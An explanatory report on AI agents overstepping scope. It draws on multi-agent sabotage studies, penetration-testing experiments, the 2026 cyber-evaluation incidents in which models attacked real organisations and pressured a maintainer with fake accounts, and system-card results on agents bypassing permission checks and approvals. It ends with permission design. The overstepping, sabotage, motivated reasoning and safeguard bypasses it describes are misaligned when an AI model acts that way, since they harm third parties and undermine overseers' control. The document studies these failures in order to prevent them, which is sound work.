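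Concern about harm is useful where ownership gives no guidance. An agent that cared about harm might avoid exaggerating the severity of its own incident because doing so could make the other agent miss its deadline. Respect for ownership alone would give it no reason to avoid this.

### Two defences and the route that survives them

Kanchi tested two defences in the incident queue, after revising it so that both agents could finish with two rounds to spare. The first was a reference monitor, a fixed program that refused any action on a resource the record had not assigned to the agent. The second was a permission checker, a smaller language model that saw the agent's identity, the proposed call and the delegation record. Each model ran 40 episodes with each defence and 40 with none. The table shows the number of episodes with a successful crossing and the number in which the other agent missed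 its deadline:

| Model | Crossings, no defence | Crossings, either defence | Missed deadlines, no defence | Missed deadlines, monitor | Missed deadlines, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor was certain to stop every crossing because it applies the same test as the program that counts them. Blocking the crossings also prevented the missed deadlines, which is a more informative result. With the monitor, both agents finished in all 40 episodes for every model. Without a defence, both finished in only 16 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek.

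The permission checker had a miss rate of zero and, under the definition fixed in advance, a false-block rate of zero. It added 10 to 30 model calls per episode, with a median of 0.82 seconds per call, while the monitor added none.

Both defences were tested under easy conditions because the record gave every incident one clear owner. In a real company, an owner field may be out of date, or a rota may change halfway through a task. The results suggest that ownership is easy to enforce once someone has written it down in a form a program can read. They don't show how well either defence works when ownership is disputed or unclear. The permission checker was also a single model with a single prompt.

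Neither defence stopped an agent from overstating the severity of its own incident. Each incident in the simulation has a warranted severity, so a higher rating is a false report. The monitor allowed such ratings because the agent owns the incident and is entitled to set its severity. The permission checker also allowed them, because it assessed each call by the resources the call named. In a separate demonstration, the checker blocked a change to the other agent's incident that would have helped that agent.

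False severity reports were rare in the episodes with a defence. Kanchi lists two by GLM-5 and one by DeepSeek under the monitor, and two by Sonnet 4.5 under the permission checker. In one of the Sonnet episodes, the false report displaced the other incident and the other agent missed its deadline. Most delays did no lasting damage because the schedule had slack, but they might do more harm in a busier queue. To catch a false rating, a defence would need evidence of the true severity that is independent of the agent. Many harmful actions that an agent is authorised to take are hard to catch for the same reason.

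### Contention without a rigged reward

Agents also interfere with each other's work when no formula rewards them for it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a shared computing cluster with 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher. The overnight budget was too small for all their jobs. A dashboard showed who owned each job, but the command for cancelling jobs worked on any of them, and the cluster's policy file included the line "there is no ownership check".

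In teams whose agents could message each other, GPT and Qwen agents stopped other agents' jobs without agreement or notice 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A language model judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements. The policy file did not forbid cancelling other people's jobs, so an agent could have read the note about ownership as permission.

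Episodes with this interference usually completed more valuable work than episodes of the same scenario without it. That is plausible when the budget is short, because stopping a routine job leaves more of the budget for an urgent one. But the owner of the routine job had not agreed to stop it.

Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it only gave advice. Both versions raised the team's score at every team size. A lead makes one agent responsible for setting priorities, so the others don't have to decide whose job comes first.

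Sometimes nobody has decided who owns the shared resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three agents that were each told to convert the same software to a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A reference monitor could not have resolved this dispute until a person had decided which instruction took priority.

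### Work that no agent owns

Dividing work clearly can leave every agent keeping to its own part and none looking after the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, call this diffusion of responsibility. They asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the share of cases it caught shows how the agents weighed safety against cost.

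The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for team-built programs than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing cases and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models. The researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

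The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 points for the lead alone. On the recommender task, it raised the safety score by 8.5 points, about two-thirds of the gap, while the lead alone made almost no difference. Group chat, mutual review and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. All the models tested were Claude models, so other families may respond differently.

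An agent appointed as safety lead is authorised to rewrite another coder's module, which might be an overstep for an ordinary coder. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since agents that take the initiative can also cause harm. An organisation that trains its agents to respect ownership more strictly would therefore also need to make some agent or person responsible for checking the combined result.

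## Scope limits in authorised security tests

In a penetration test, an organisation has people attack its systems to find weaknesses. Scanning a network and trying to break into it are the assigned work, so an agent that holds back only from harmful actions would get little guidance from that rule. A written scope separates the test from an intrusion, usually by listing the addresses that the owner has agreed to let the testers attack. The same command can be authorised against one address and illegal against the next, so an agent can't tell whether a command is allowed from what it does.

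A written scope also removes much of the ambiguity about targets that agents face in ordinary operations, because it lists the permitted addresses. If agents target an address outside that list, vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

### Human testers with and without a model

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for *Beyond Automation* and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network, under the same scope.

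The researchers counted each operation against an unauthorised machine, and each scan of an unauthorised subnet (a block of network addresses), as one out-of-scope attempt. The 20 testers with a model made 505 such attempts, and the 20 without made 8. Fifteen of those with a model made at least one attempt, compared with 2 of those without. Four testers made 87% of the 505 attempts, but when they and their partners are excluded, 11 of the 16 remaining testers with a model still made at least one, compared with 2 of the 16 without. When the agent worked alone on the same network, it made 73 out-of-scope attempts.

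Testers were assigned the model at random, so it very probably caused the difference. It may have done so partly by making them more productive. Testers with the model averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the others, and a tester who gets further into a network has more chances to stray. But 15 of the testers with the model strayed, while only 13 obtained findings on the internal network, and the agent working alone never got inside. The study also covers just one network and one model. The researchers chose that model partly because it seldom refuses authorised security work on safety grounds, so a more cautious model might stray less.

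All 20 testers gave the model the authorised scope at the start. In one session, the tester asked it to check the connection to two authorised subnets. The model found another subnet, which was outside the scope, and tested that too without being asked.

In another session, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next step, and the tester selected that option. The model treated the selection as authorisation. It later recognised that the network was outside the original scope but carried on, relying on the tester's earlier approval.

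In a real test, that approval would normally be invalid, because only the owner of the systems can extend the scope. The tester may also have assumed that the model would offer only permitted options, so each may have relied on the other to check the list. An agent needs to know whether the person giving an approval has the authority to change the limit, and whether they realise that they are changing it. It can't simply ignore later approvals, since a manager may properly grant an exception to a freeze.

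Supervision worked when a tester noticed the problem. One tester forbade the out-of-scope targets that the model had proposed, and the model left them alone. In another session, the model itself refused to test networks outside the scope but later took out-of-scope actions.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Among the 60 who mostly gave a model a whole goal to pursue, 43% said that one of their most common problems was the model going beyond scope or safety limits. The share was 6–26% among those who delegated less. One respondent said that limits can be lost when the harness compresses the context, but that a model may also fail to follow limits that are still there. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China.

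### What the agents had been told in the July 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached outside systems, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure that month. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. The isolation was meant to contain the agent, so it exceeded its technical permission as well as its authorisation.

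Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and examined what the models had been told.

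All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve secret data from a fictional target. Every prompt included the false statement that the agent had no internet access, and none named the systems that were in scope. The designers may have seen no need to list them if they believed that the agent could reach nothing else. They would then have been relying on isolation to limit the scope. When the isolation failed, the agents had no written scope to consult.

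The four models reached different conclusions about what they were allowed to attack:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.
- An internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down. It took neighbouring machines for targets belonging to other contestants and attacked them, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
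- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the internet it had reached was a simulation.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside machines as part of the exercise. It had tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 session and interrupted it with questions. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

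They then replayed the cases with changes to what Opus 4.7 saw. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had mostly failed to recognise the limit, and it respected the limit once somebody stated it.

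Mythos 5 is a harder case. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly called the internet a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that description and admitted that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the incident's tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but during the incident it had clearly described only about 1% of the results that way.

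### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident in its own evaluations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told them to avoid the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

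In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic still judged the behaviour severe.

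The task included a list of exclusions, but the maintainer was not on it. In a few later replies, Mythos 5 cited the omission as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. A list of exclusions can't name every stranger on the internet, so it is a much weaker limit than a list of permitted targets.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) is accompanied by a full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes replays starting just before the agent submitted the code. The researchers compacted the session into a summary and added up to 16 clarifications, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did could reach anyone. In separate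 copies, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that the attack would cause real harm and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and the number of attacks fell to 3 in 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

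Other models showed the same gap between judgement and action. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

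Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a specified target in scope, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. They also looked at the reasons models gave when they didn't:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Scope or harm |
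| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Scope or harm |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Scope or harm |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that it respects scope, because it might well have gone further if the attack had been easier. The low rates for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, since those models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead overstate how often it would exceed scope, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and might behave differently if it believed that real people were involved.

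### Failing to recognise a limit and acting anyway

The replays don't quite show that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong and did it regardless, because the judgement and the action came from separate copies of the model. A direct question about harm prompts the model to consider it, whereas an agent focused on its task may never do so. In the replays where models attacked, they reasoned explicitly about real-world harm only 11–57% of the time, depending on the model.

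Anthropic tested scope reminders by replaying the Mythos 5 incident and inserting a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the agent had taken three more turns after the message. The message was still in the context, so the agent's own recent activity seems to have weakened the reminder's effect.

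Inattention doesn't explain everything. When Mythos 5 admitted its actions might cause harm, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and insisted everything was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file in the maintainer's project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training has rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic,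 which had access, found no single root cause.

Few cases clearly show a model recognising a limit and acting anyway. They include the three replays in which Mythos 5 attacked despite an instruction not to. The penetration-testing session with the selected option is closer to a mistake about authority, because the model knew the original scope but believed the tester had changed it. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, treating a system as authorised because it was reachable.

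A plain statement of scope stopped Opus 4.7, but facts about who owned the target did not. Mythos 5 also responded much better to a prohibition than to 16 clarifications from which it could have inferred one. An organisation would therefore do better to write "do not touch this system" than to explain who owns it and trust the agent to draw the conclusion, although neither approach will reliably stop an agent that reasons its way around the limit.

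Anthropic believes such severe behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. AISI's replays provide no evidence either way, because they all concern security exercises. But Opus 4.7's mistake closely resembles one made in everyday work, by the agent that was told "cancel my job" and relied on the name alone.

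## Training models to stay within scope

An agent that reasons its way around a limit may have learned to do so in training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on finishing the task, an agent that stops to ask usually scores worse than one that guesses correctly.

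### When guessing earns more than asking

Suppose that Alex's request to delete the stale artifacts for some tickets comes up in training. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Alex means everyone's artifacts and a 40% chance that Alex means only Alex's own. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, here 0.6. A correct deletion earns 1, a wrong one earns −*w*, and asking first earns *r*. The expected reward for guessing is *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*, so guessing beats asking whenever

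*p* > (*r* + *w*) / (1 + *w*).

If nobody in the training environment can answer, the reward *r* for asking a question is 0. If a simulated user answers, the agent can finish correctly, and *r* is 1 minus a penalty for the interruption, here 0.2.

| Training set-up | *w* | *r* | The agent should guess if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for completion only, nobody answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for wrong actions, nobody answers | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
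| Reward for completion only, a user answers | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Penalty for wrong actions, a user answers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Heavy penalty, a user answers | 9 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

At 60% confidence, the agent should guess in the first two set-ups and ask in the other three. A penalty above 1.5 would also stop it from guessing when nobody answers. But asking would still bring no reward, so the agent might learn to give up.

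The penalty also works only if the grader detects the wrong action. In the tidying test by Qu and colleagues, one agent deleted the only copy of some credentials and still passed the automatic check. If the grader catches a fraction *d* of wrong actions and scores the rest as successes, the threshold becomes 1 − (1 − *r*) / (*d*(1 + *w*)). With *w* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.9 when the grader catches every wrong action and 0.8 when it catches half. When it catches a tenth, the threshold is zero and the agent scores best by always guessing.

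An agent that is wrongly confident won't ask, even if it was trained with a perfect grader. Alex's request looks complete, so an agent might put *p* at 0.99 and delete everything without asking. Training therefore has to make the agent's confidence more accurate as well as penalise mistakes more heavily.

This argument concerns what a completion reward would favour and doesn't establish what any developer's training has done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively. We would expect this if completion rewards were partly responsible, but models could also learn the same habits from text they are trained on before reinforcement learning.

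### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. In an accompanying explanation, OpenAI expects agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

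Those two aims can conflict. If Alex doesn't define "stale", an agent can fill in that detail by picking a sensible cut-off date. But it oversteps if it also decides, in much the same way, that Alex meant everyone's artifacts. The agent has to judge which gaps the user would be happy for it to fill.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in training them. Anthropic recognises three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. If Alex's employer built the clean-up agent, a change freeze might come from the operator and the request from the user, and the agent would need to take account of both. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific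 guidelines, including on connecting to tools, because such guidelines often contain context that the model lacks by default.

A company's own change freezes and ownership rules are also context of this kind, but no developer can train them into a model that thousands of companies use. Training can at most teach the model to look for such rules and follow the ones it finds.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving a user's edits alone

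People often edit files while a coding agent is working on them, and OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. It also noted that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that lose data. To train GPT-5.3-Codex not to overstep in this way, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions to the harness so that the agent would clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on.

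OpenAI measured the result with a test of how well models avoid destructive actions. According to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI, successive Codex models scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76. GPT-5.3-Codex then scored 0.88, which halved the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1.

The simulated edits probably contributed, but these figures can't isolate their effect because successive releases usually differ in many other ways. The earlier models may also have had some relevant training, since OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two releases before, already had a section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

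The reward was for leaving someone's work alone, which an agent can do without asking anything, so it doesn't test whether rewarding well-judged questions would reduce out-of-scope actions. A developer could test this by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, with a simulated user who answers questions from both. One copy would be rewarded only for completing tasks, and the other would also gain or lose reward depending on whether each question was worth asking. Comparing their out-of-scope actions on unfamiliar tasks would show the effect of the extra reward, whereas AuthorizationBench found only a correlation between asking and overstepping less.

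### The trend across OpenAI's releases

Developers report many of their safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's results have not improved steadily. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article on file deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's June 2026 system card gave a rate of destructive behaviour of 0.019% in internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are very low, but Sol's was about six times as high. OpenAI had also warned that Sol tended towards "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

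In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests:

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting Auto-Review | Retrying or bypassing an action that a permission checker had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting Warnings | Looking for a way around an access error or policy restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Simulated workplaces, no confirmation policy | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
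| Simulated workplaces, with the policy | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed internal coding tasks | A severe flag from an automatic monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have improved on them by practising them. The results are fairly good evidence that training on some restrictions carries over to others. Still, Astra looked for a way around nearly one barrier in five. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and the test left out safeguards that might have blocked the attempts.

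The confirmation policy instructs the agent when to pause for the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. OpenAI trains Astra to follow it. Adding the policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, close to Astra's rate of 6.8% without the policy. Astra's rate fell to 4.3% with it. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

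The replayed coding tasks are closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model produce a new final turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Flags for milder behaviour also fell, from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

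Several of Astra's severe flags came from routine requests. In one, a user asked for fake members in a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it used an administrative connection to write the memberships straight into the database. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and merge the results. Astra enabled every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The first bypass affected one workspace, but the helper would have run every hour with excessive permissions until somebody noticed.

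An outside test was less favourable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated security exercises, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own security test ranked Sol and Astra the other way round. It gave the models extremely hard exercises and planted an easier but unauthorised target inside the test system. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI penalises cheating in training, so Astra may have recognised the planted target as a way to cheat but not applied the same caution to third parties' projects. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to treat respect for scope as a single quality that a model has more or less of.

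OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had acted deceptively and without users' permission in internal tests, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model did not meet the company's standards for scope, authorisation and reporting its own actions. So OpenAI does act on these measurements, and a later model in the same line can do worse on them.

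OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Its main findings, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were that the two new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

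His concern is reasonable, but test awareness doesn't seem to explain all of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, the possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where it appeared in either model's reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This comparison can't rule out test awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

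### Recklessness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic calls a model "reckless" if it ignores common-sense or stated limits on its actions while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic ran two tests of destructive behaviour on Claude Mythos Preview. One had the agent act on an artificial system, and the other resampled the model's behaviour from Claude Code sessions, much as OpenAI did with its staff's tasks.

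Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 was then roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind the older Mythos Preview on alignment overall. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goal. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. If they are right, teaching such a model to recognise boundaries would not be enough, because it already recognises some of the ones it crosses.

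These tests did not prepare Anthropic for the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic named recklessness as one of two recurring problems in the incidents, and judged them more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. The incidents also increased Anthropic's uncertainty about the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, so it raised its assessment of that risk from "very low" to "low".

### The cost of asking too often

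A developer could make an agent safer by raising the penalty for wrong actions until the agent asked about nearly everything. Under the heavy penalty in the worked example, an agent that was 95% sure of each choice would still ask every time. Over a task with 40 such choices, Alex would answer 40 questions to prevent about two mistakes. That is worth doing if each mistake could delete a live database, but not if each would only misname a temporary file. A single penalty can't suit both cases, so the reward needs to reflect how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to undo.

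Greater caution doesn't always make a model less useful. Opus 4.8 took fewer destructive actions than its predecessor and also refused fewer requests unnecessarily. This suggests that better judgement can reduce both kinds of error at once, although a needless refusal isn't the same as a needless question.

After asking for permission, an agent also has to wait for a valid answer. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI summarises in the model's card, the model often tried to ask the user for permission (81%). But it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%), and in some of those cases its reasoning identified them as automated. A reward for asking could encourage agents to proceed without a valid answer if the grader only checks that they asked.

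### How far to rely on a model's disposition

Unlike written rules and narrow credentials, training can cover limits that nobody thought to write down, like most of those broken in the cases that Yang and colleagues collected. A trained habit also survives when a harness compacts the conversation. Chen found that models kept protecting personal data after losing the instruction to do so. In Kanchi's simulations, some newer models needed no ownership check to refuse to sabotage another agent's work.

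But a user can't inspect a model's disposition the way an administrator can inspect a permission. The disposition can also change when the model changes. A company that moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had an agent more prone to destructive actions, even with the same credentials and rules.

Low rates can also add up. An organisation running 10,000 tasks a day would see about six severe flags a day if Astra's rate held. The real number could be quite different, because OpenAI's figure covers single turns by its own staff's agents and depends on an automatic monitor. More capable agents may also do more harm when they fail. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, describes the model as both the company's best-aligned at the time and its greatest alignment risk, partly because people have less reason to supervise a model that seems reliable.

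Training a model to stay within scope is most useful for unstated limits that other controls can't express. It is a poor choice as the only protection for a live database, where one failure in several thousand tasks may be too many. A credential with narrower permissions could prevent the loss whatever the agent decides.

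## Permission design that narrows what an agent can do

A credential can enforce a limit only after somebody has written the limit as a test that a program can run. "Leave other people's artifacts alone" isn't such a test yet, because the store would need to identify which agent is calling, whom the agent works for and who owns each artifact. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes instructions, which only advise an agent, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which other software enforces.

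### From a written limit to an enforced one

Enforcement starts with a separate identity for the agent. If an agent runs under Alex's login, the store can't restrict the agent without also restricting Alex. With its own account, the agent can have fewer permissions than Alex, the log shows which deletions it made, and an administrator can disable it without locking Alex out. The account should also record whom the agent is working for, since the name "clean-up agent 4" alone doesn't identify whose artifacts it may delete.

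The agent then needs a credential for the task. An issuing service could read Alex's ticket and create a token that lets the agent delete artifacts in the development store and expires in an hour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that revokes such tokens as soon as a subtask ends. It is meant to prevent "lingering authority", a permission that outlasts the work it was for. However, a short lifetime doesn't limit what the agent can do while the token is valid.

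Allow and deny rules narrow the calls an agent can make. In Claude Code, the harness checks deny rules first, then rules that make it ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic notes that the harness enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can't change them. A deny rule still applies when the user has switched off permission prompts, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. Because deny rules are checked first, a team that denies every command to its cloud provider during a freeze can't let one approved command through by adding a narrower allow rule.

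Rules about the text of a command are also easy to get around, even by accident. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which an automated search found weaknesses in 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. Even a well-meaning agent that isn't searching for bypasses may well try another form of a command after a refusal. A deletion tool with separate fields for the store and the artifact is easier to restrict, because a rule can test those values directly.

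Ownership rules need a reference monitor that reads the delegation record, like the one in Kanchi's incident queue. For Alex's clean-up, the monitor would compare each artifact's owner with the person listed for the agent's account. The check doesn't use the agent's reasons, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation makes no difference. However, a wrong name in the owner field would still let the agent delete a colleague's artifact.

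Finally, a team can keep irreversible operations behind a second credential. The agent's ordinary token might create and edit databases but not delete them, and a person would have to release the second credential for each deletion. This works only if the second credential, unlike the token at PocketOS, is out of the agent's reach. The team also has to know which operations are irreversible, which can be hard to recognise when one call can delete a volume along with its backups.

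### One change freeze in four forms

Suppose Alex's team freezes its live invoicing service from 6 p.m. on Thursday until 9 a.m. on Monday. On Friday, Alex asks an agent to fix a bug in it. The team could put the freeze in any of four places:

| Form of the freeze | If the agent forgets it | If the agent misreads it | If the agent tries another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | It can release the fix | It can make any change it thinks is exempt | Nothing stops it |
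| A line in a repository instruction file | It can release the fix, though a new session loads the line again | It can make any change it thinks is exempt | Nothing stops it |
| A check in the deployment pipeline | The pipeline halts the release | The pipeline halts the release | A direct change to the live service can still succeed |
| A time condition on the credential | The live service refuses the change | The live service refuses the change | The service refuses every route that uses this credential, but may accept another credential |

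An instruction in the prompt takes seconds to write and can describe exceptions in ordinary language. But context compaction may remove it, and an agent told not to "release anything" might decide that a database correction isn't a release.

Alex can put the freeze in an instruction file instead of having to remember to mention it each time. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes its contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because agents follow longer files less reliably. It also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules, so an old line such as "release fixes as soon as the tests pass" could override the freeze. Claude Code also won't see the freeze if it is written only in AGENTS.md, the equivalent file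 for some other agents, unless CLAUDE.md imports that file.

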